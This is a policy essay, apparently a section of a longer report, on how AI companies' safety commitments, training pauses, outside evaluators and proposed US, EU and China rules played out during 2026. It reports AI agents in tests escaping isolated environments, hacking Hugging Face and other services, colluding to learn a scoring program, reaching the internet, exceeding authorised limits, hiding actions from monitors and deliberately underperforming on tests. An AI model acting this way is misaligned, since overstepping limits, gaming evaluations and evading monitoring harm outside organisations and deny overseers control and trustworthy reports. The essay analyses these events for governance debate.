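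Early policies were vague, and some people defended this. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argued that companies should publish rough commitments and keep improving them, as they do with products, because thorough research on AI risks could take decades. He asked critics to judge a policy less by its rigour than by how often the company revises it and whether the company eventually resolves the questions it left open. However, the freedom to revise commitments also lets companies drop them when they become expensive.

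Anthropic had dropped one of its safety promises by May 2025. Its 2023 policy said it would define the fourth of its danger levels, including tests for early warning signs, before training models at the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections but without those tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one did set capability thresholds for the fourth level. Anthropic kept its central commitment by adding the third-level protections after its tests suggested that the model might help novices make biological weapons.

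In February 2026 Anthropic weakened the central commitment as well. It had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the revised policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The revised policy rests on the replacement argument. It removes the promise in close races, when the pressure to skimp on safety is greatest.

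### A model kept off the market

Anthropic's conduct that same month was more cautious than its new policy. Claude Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic at first gave it only to selected organisations, which could then repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool. In an October post quoted by Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote that the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Amodei also wrote that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and that biological risks might soon follow.

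This was a long delay by the industry's standards, and no accident had forced it. But Anthropic delayed only the model's general release and kept developing its successors.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems, in an environment with no direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) said the models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, they then entered Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a second unknown flaw. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services.

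METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

OpenAI could probably have prevented the attack with protections it already had. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company believes the safeguards on its public products would have stopped the agents. OpenAI had not applied its monitoring to every research run in which models used tools. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company, also questions how quickly OpenAI resumed work with the same models after a partial repair. By OpenAI's own account, more care would have prevented at least this smaller kind of harm.

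By the end of July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatures and points out that the signatories ask for preparation and do not call for anyone to slow down now. Signing it therefore required no sacrifice from the companies, but he takes it as proof that many employees expect AI research to accelerate soon and are terrified of the result.

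### The pauses of August

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold and restarted it on 28 August under stricter security rules.

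OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra, which had taken no part in the attack, because the model might have reached a critical level of skill at cyberattacks, the company said on 7 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety policy, first published in 2023, required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. This is the best example of a conditional commitment working as intended, because a promise that required little of OpenAI in 2023 delayed a valuable product in 2026. OpenAI released Astra in early September and at first limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

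Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), published on 19 August, reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Two weeks later, Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks after its models attacked outside organisations during tests. The pause may already have been under way when Anthropic made its claim, which is a good reason not to rely on companies' descriptions of their own safety.

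### Letting outsiders in

In his September essay, Amodei cited the speed of progress since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face as his two reasons for pacing. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that was more capable but no better aligned could hijack computers across the entire internet. His first proposal was that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to its employees' access, as some banks do with supervisors. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents.

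Anthropic committed to this regardless of what its rivals did. Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. OpenAI quickly pledged to match the commitment, as Amodei's "Race to the Top" predicts rivals will do when one company adopts a safety measure.

OpenAI had already tried the idea on a small scale. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI's offices between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They were escorted and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring.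 OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. OpenAI later said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

Two visitors found a serious weakness in three weeks, but readers could not judge how much of the report the company had withheld. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the developers still withhold some of the access they promised evaluators, partly to protect trade secrets. Trade secrets also limited what METR could publish in its November report on Anthropic.

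### A second escape and a shelved model

Despite the August repairs, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet on 20 September. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped using them with tools.

During its pause in training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet, but they found no easy way to do so while hiding their activity from the monitors. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

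The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that the agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool widely used outside OpenAI, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's maintainers have since released corrected versions.

On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, news came that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, and in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. Customers already had the original GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI gave up the income from an improved version. The decision did not stop OpenAI from developing further models, and training was under way again three days later.

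### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Amodei denied that any incident had caused the delay. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes his promise to extend the delay if the company is "not satisfied" with its progress by January.

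Anthropic also gave up staff time. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

Two smaller restrictions came with the delay. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable, though it can use the model for safety work immediately. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

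### OpenAI's proposed limit

Later the same day, OpenAI called for limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argued that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Altman and Brockman wanted shared standards to avoid putting cautious developers "at a competitive disadvantage", according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*.

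OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to each word that actually comes next in a text of *N* words, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, and a model that predicts text better scores lower. Developers' figures would be comparable only if they used the same test text and counted words in the same way. Perplexity could also miss some dangerous improvements, because reinforcement learning and better tools can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI would therefore use other evaluations too. It wants the first threshold to depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the model, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to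 preserve human control*.

OpenAI also decided to publish its perplexity figures over time, despite their commercial sensitivity. The rest of the proposal requires no sacrifice from OpenAI until somebody sets a limit. The proposal resembles the yearly limit OpenAI suggested in 2023, but adds a possible unit of measurement and a condition for going further.

### What the companies gave up

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it gave up | How long | Trigger | Who verified it |
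|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | About 4 months | The model's skill at cyberattacks | Customers could see that it was not on general sale |
| July–August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | 2 weeks | Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's own account only |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Longer than the 2-week pause | Hugging Face attack and Astra's capabilities | OpenAI's own account only |
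| August | OpenAI | Parts of Astra's development and an earlier release | Several weeks | Tests of Astra's skill at cyberattacks | OpenAI's own account only |
| Summer | Anthropic | Training of some unreleased models | Several weeks | Attacks by its own models during tests | Anthropic's own account only |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI | Training and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | A model reached the internet | OpenAI's own account only |
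| 28 September | OpenAI | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date given | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests | Customers could see that it did not go on sale |
| November–January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic | Nobody outside has confirmed the dates |
| From November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capability research | 14 days per model | No incident | Anthropic's own account only |
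| From November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it detects misuse better | Risk of misuse | Customers can see what is on sale |

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would use up half its lead. The length of task that the best models can complete has recently doubled every four months. At that rate, it grows by about 27% in six weeks and doubles in the four months that Anthropic held back Mythos.

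OpenAI's two general pauses lasted a total of 25 days, and the company says the September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Brockman also said OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive.

Permanent safeguards may slow development more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. If the total were fixed, monitoring would take about one sixth of it, equivalent to losing two months of those models' work every year. The loss to the whole company is smaller because the monitoring covers only part of what OpenAI does. But OpenAI has accepted a continuing loss, which is better evidence of a lasting change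 than a short pause is.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, 11 days after its stock market debut, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. The rise is weak evidence of what the delay cost, because Anthropic had already told investors about it in October and, as Tech Trenches points out, funds tracking a global share index had to buy the stock that same day.

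### How rivals responded

Google showed no sign of slowing down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, the day it launched Gemini 4 Neon and claimed first place on a ranking of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick, a Google manager, spoke of "early signs of recursive self-improvement" at the company.

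Neon came out 12 days before Anthropic's announcement, so the release was not a response to it. Neon came after OpenAI's September pause, but Google had probably done most of the training before then. The start date of Google's next large training run, compared with the date it had planned, will be a better test, but only Google can make that comparison at present.

The events of 2026 fit only part of *Coordinated Pausing*. OpenAI found dangerous capabilities and behaviour, paused, added safeguards and resumed. The paper also calls for other developers to pause when one does, which did not happen. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it, but Anthropic's own summer pause followed incidents with its own models.

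Google and Meta reported similar break-ins by their models, though Google did so four months late, after the Wall Street Journal inquired. Neither company announced a pause in training, but Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

Rivals therefore copied the policies and the pledge on evaluators, which required little sacrifice, but not the decisions to stop training, which required more. This weakens the case that one company's pause will slow the industry, but it doesn't make the pauses futile. As the earlier worked example showed, a pause can help even if no rival responds, as long as the gain in the careful company's own safety outweighs its lower chance of winning. Nobody has measured either effect for the real pauses, but the pauses did remove flaws through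 which agents could escape.

### What sceptics say

Tech Trenches makes the fullest case that Anthropic's delay is marketing. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors in its share prospectus of 26 October, then presented the same delay as leadership on safety once its shares were trading. Meanwhile, it kept selling new products, including two models released ten days before its stock market debut.

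The prospectus also supports Anthropic's account. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company did move something. Anthropic would also have had little reason to move more than 100 people off their previous work if safety had been only a sales pitch. Giving up that work was a real sacrifice whatever the original date was, though only insiders can confirm the numbers.

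A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the delay is part of the normal training cycle. Anthropic may recently have finished pretraining one group of models and now need its computers for the later stages of their training, in which case it would have given up little. Other commenters reply that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, and that Anthropic would be risking its reputation for a very small gain. Both replies are plausible, but neither is evidence of what the training schedule was. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, notes that safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about the same amount, which would mean a delay puts Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than it seems to.

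An embedded evaluator could settle much of this dispute. Pretraining a frontier model uses many chips for a long time, so an evaluator with access to the company's plans and computer records could check when it was due to begin and when it did. The 14-day rule would be harder to enforce, because Anthropic itself decides whether research counts as safety work.

Critics also accuse the companies of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to protect themselves from competition. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) replied that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe in the danger. But sincere people can still write rules that suit their company. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that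 if rules cover only developers who can afford large legal teams, those developers will write them and shut out newcomers. Such rules would exempt most small companies, but they could make it harder for a new company to reach the frontier.

The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) describes another complaint, that the employees' letter asks Washington to stop work that the industry could in theory stop itself. A company could stop its own work but could not make its rivals stop. Amodei adds that some coordination between companies is legally difficult without the government's help. These points answer the complaint about collective slowing, but they don't explain why the companies could not have monitored their own experiments properly before July.

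### Restraint before and after an incident

Several of the year's pauses followed an incident. They show that developers will stop briefly after a visible failure, when the problem is obvious and carrying on may bring legal trouble or another embarrassment. These pauses led to real repairs. Stopping after the harm is done is useful while failures are small enough to recover from, as the attack on Hugging Face was, but it cannot help with a first failure that people do not survive or cannot reverse.

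Restraint before an incident is therefore better evidence about whether companies could avoid an AI takeover. Anthropic held back Mythos because of what it could do. OpenAI slowed Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results. In all three cases, the company gave up income before the model had done any known harm, which contradicts the claim that competition makes voluntary restraint impossible.

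These cases also have limits. The Astra decisions came after the Hugging Face attack had made OpenAI more alert to danger. Amodei cited the same attack in his September essay as a reason to slow down, so even Anthropic's "proactive" delay was partly a response to it. In each case where tests prompted the decision, the tests had revealed the danger, but a model that hid its abilities or intentions might give a developer no reason to stop.

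Both companies have now made much larger promises. Amodei says he will stop if he no longer believes safe AI is possible, and OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find out he was wrong about safety and then stop. The 2023 policies at least named capabilities to test for, but neither new promise specifies a test result that would make the company stop.

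## Whether laws and agreements can arrive in time

A law could name a test result that requires every developer to stop, which no company's promise does yet. But legislators often need years to act, while AI models improve greatly within months. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses.

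### How long the laws took

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, began in August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the Act's separate duties for "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

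US states have acted before the federal government. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also requires audits from 2028.

| Measure | Proposed | Duties begin | Time taken | In force before an arrival in late 2027? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 months | Yes |
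| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 months | Barely, if at all |
| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products | April 2021 | August 2028 | 87 months | No |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315, audits | Passed early 2026 | 2028 | About 2 years from passage | No |
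| Federal FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Not passed | – | Only if Congress moves unusually fast |

The length of task that AI can complete has recently doubled every four months. At that rate, it would grow about 45-fold in the 22 months that the RAISE Act took. The table leaves out failed attempts. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and counting from that bill's introduction, the state took about 23 months to bring a law into effect.

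If transformative AI arrived in late 2027, three of these measures would already apply, but they mostly require companies to assess risks and disclose information. The AI Act goes further, because the Commission can restrict a dangerous model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. This power may not help if a developer loses control of a model it uses only in its own laboratories. The high-risk duties would come too late in that case, but legislators did not design them to prevent an AI takeover.

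A law passed early can be replaced before people need it. Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with a law based on giving notice. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), EPIC complained that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

### Why the first laws required so little

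Amodei explains that Anthropic supported only transparency laws in 2025 because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic had this problem with its own safety policy. Amodei warns that requirements that matter very little can take up 95% of compliance effort while some of the biggest risks are not covered. Such mistakes are much harder to fix in a statute than in a company's policy.

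By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough to justify binding rules like those for aircraft. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block the release of a model that failed. He advised against going further for now.

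Five months later he did go further. His November essay proposes five principles for a federal law covering companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test and audit the models, and the government can block internal training and use as well as release.
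3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A much more capable model has to wait before it may help to build its successor.
5. The government blocks the training or deployment of models that pass set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

Even if Congress had passed Amodei's June proposals immediately, by November they would have fallen short of what he wanted. This is a good argument for laws that officials can adjust, and suggests that the November list may soon look incomplete too.

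### Rules that do not depend on a date

Because nobody knows when AI will become dangerous, a rule that starts on a fixed date may come too early or too late. Under Amodei's fifth principle, the rule would apply once a model reached a stated capability, whether in 2027 or 2040. But the rule would fail if the tests missed the capability, and GPT-6 Astra has already deliberately underperformed on some tests without the monitors detecting it. Somebody also has to judge whether safety has improved enough.

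In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project doubts that anyone can avoid disputes over such judgements, given how little is known about measuring these risks. He still wants the government to have the power to block models, because he trusts companies less. But he would rather control the pace by capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure safety, although a cap would not stop researchers from finding more efficient methods.

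The FRONTIER Act, the leading federal bill, also uses computing power to decide which companies it covers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. As methods improve, a developer may be able to build an equally dangerous model with less computing power and escape the rule. An agency that can change the threshold can close this gap without waiting for a new statute. The AI Act lets the European Commission change the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. However, an agency could also loosen the rule under pressure from industry, or lack the experts to notice that the rule needs tightening.

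### Powers prepared for an emergency

Legislators can also create a power years before anyone has to use it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A preliminary determination would be enough for a provisional order, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system caused certain kinds of catastrophe.

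An official could use such a power within days, but only if they recognised the danger and were willing to act. The FRONTIER Act's version allows action before any harm occurs, whereas an order that can be issued only after a catastrophe may come too late. A government could also abuse the power by threatening a company it dislikes. Amodei would therefore limit the power to his four dangers and add protections against political favouritism.

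Incident reporting exists because officials need to hear about problems early. Utah's HB 286, which failed in 2026, would have given developers 15 days to report. That is short compared with a legislative session, but an attack by hundreds of AI agents can happen faster. Companies also can't report incidents they haven't noticed. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter article critical of AI companies, describes OpenAI's agents probing government databases for months and posting users' images publicly, all without the company's knowledge.

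Required risk assessments and audits may become a formality. In his response to the November essay, Mowshowitz supports both but doubts that a law could specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. Evaluators inside a company could check whether its practice matches its reports, but developers have already withheld some access to protect trade secrets.

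### What a waiting period would achieve

Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model is allowed to help improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which no human is involved.

The rule delays progress by less than the length of the wait, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. If the new model would make research *r* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *w* days costs

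*w* × (1 − 1/*r*)

days of progress. Suppose each new model makes research 1.3 times as fast. A 75-day wait then costs about 17 days per model, or about three and a half months over six models. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted voluntarily, costs about 3 days per model and less than three weeks over six.

Lifland's more detailed model gives results of a similar size. He assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement in a model. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. He estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next model puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this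 estimate is slightly too low. All these figures are uncertain.

Some critics think this is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when the driver needs to stop.

A 60-to-90-day wait also gives evaluators time to study a model before it influences the next one and to report problems while people can still correct them, which may matter more than the extra months. The rule would fail if developers avoided it by splitting a large improvement into several small ones or by describing capability research as safety research. An American rule would also leave developers in other countries free to continue.

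### The president and Congress

President Trump has rejected a slowdown. He responded to Amodei's September essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins," as quoted in Alberto's newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*. His administration has also opposed state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Utah's HB 286 had passed a House committee without dissent when the White House said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill died in the state Senate.

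On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' capabilities, support an internal verification team, use an independent auditor and make a board committee responsible for the process. AI Central notes that the 308-word text uses "should" throughout and contains no deadlines, named auditors or penalties.

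The companies could agree quickly partly because the accord was not binding. It may still speed up legislation, since it states that the measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations". AI Central sees this line as a way for the largest companies to write rules that they already meet but that smaller rivals would struggle to afford.

Congress has become more likely to act since the midterm elections in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 259 seats for Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In a September poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Some Republicans have also introduced proposals to slow AI development.

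Members of Congress still disagree on what to pass. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Other bills focus on audits, incident reports or liability. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by early September. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

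Democrats also need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted.

A weak federal law could even slow the response by stopping states from acting. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bipartisan House draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," the Utah lawmaker Doug Fiefia said, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). At the recent rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about 500-fold in that time. Technology companies reply that conflicting state rules are costly, especially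 for small businesses. In November Representative Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two main authors, outlined a version that would let states keep stricter laws, which Amodei also wants.

### Agreement with China

If the US government refuses to fall behind China, a purely American slowdown can last only as long as the country's lead. Amodei says this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. He has also argued that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. He hopes to lengthen the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, and Congress may add such restrictions to the annual defence bill. Lifland thinks safety needs many years of slowdown, which would probably require a deal with China. He would pause American AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious,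 then resume slowly if negotiations failed.

The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in late September they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. They also agreed to create a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (Reuters, 2026).

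Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI, and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions. Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). These commitments could prevent some disasters, but they do not limit how fast either country trains more capable models. Reuters expected the two leaders to meet again in Miami in December.

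China has reason to distrust proposals that come with chip controls. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development", according to Alberto. Amodei's June essay proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries, though he expects the benefits of membership to attract other countries eventually. Chip controls that give American developers time to slow down may therefore make China less willing to do the same.

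### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Competition law makes it risky for companies to slow down together before a law requires it. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat a pacing agreement as a deal among rivals to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing legal protections for joint research cover only part of such an agreement.

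Agreements to slow AI development already carry legal risk. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that a suit filed within ten days of Amodei's September essay claims the slowdown could harm paying subscribers. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption.

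Officials have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies would be shielding themselves from competitors. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that companies need no exemption because the law already allows genuine cooperation on safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

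Kanter's argument is convincing for sharing information about a security flaw, but less so for agreeing on when to train the next model. In 2014 the government published guidance on exchanging technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that it does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. Stanley Woodward, who now leads the antitrust division, has said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting".

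Antitrust law is mainly a problem for voluntary agreements between companies, which they would need most while legislation was pending. It does not prevent one company from pausing on its own. Nor would it seriously obstruct a federal law requiring every developer to wait, because companies would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with their rivals.

### Starting before the need is evident

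Legislators have sometimes acted quickly enough on AI. California and New York passed their transparency laws before the attack on Hugging Face, and both laws would apply before an arrival in late 2027. Laws that would let the American government stop a dangerous model are the most likely to be late, because Congress began serious work on them only in 2026.

A federal bill introduced in January 2027 would take effect in January 2028 if it moved as fast as SB 53, and in November 2028 if it took as long as the RAISE Act. Even if it took 87 months, like the slowest part of the AI Act, it would apply from April 2034, four years before Ord's median date for transformative AI. New laws may therefore come too late if transformative AI arrives in 2027, but in time for most later dates.

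Legislators also choose much of the delay. More than half of the wait for the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems comes after the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. New York allowed a year between the governor's signature and the start of the RAISE Act, while California allowed three months for SB 53. The EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act, but only about eight months to propose and adopt the amendment that postponed it.

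## How safety researchers have revised their plans

Most plans for making AI safe would require companies to give up more time than they have so far, and Congress may not act before 2028. Several safety researchers have published plans for this situation, and a few have explained what went wrong with earlier plans. Their judgements are informed but may be biased, because people who have spent years on alignment have a motive to believe the work matters, and those worn out by it may be too quick to conclude that it is hopeless.

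In *Have we already lost?* (2026), three essays written in April, a researcher who helped write the original proposal for responsible scaling policies concludes that we have not, although the situation looked much worse than it had in 2024. "Lost" here means that catastrophe has become both likely and effectively outside the safety community's control. One reader objected that other people, for example in government, might still steer AI even if safety researchers could not. The objection is fair, and it makes it harder to show that everything is lost.

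### The plan of 2024

As the author understood it, the plan in mid-2024 had three steps:

1. Buy time. Companies would promise to pause if their models became dangerous. A less favoured alternative was for a careful company to get far enough ahead to spend many months of its lead on safety.
2. Get useful work from AI. Developers would build models that could make researchers two or three times as productive, and find ways to align or control them. These methods did not have to work on anything much more capable.
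3. Turn that work into technical and political solutions for superintelligence. The author thinks people put the least effort into this step, and many hoped to improvise.

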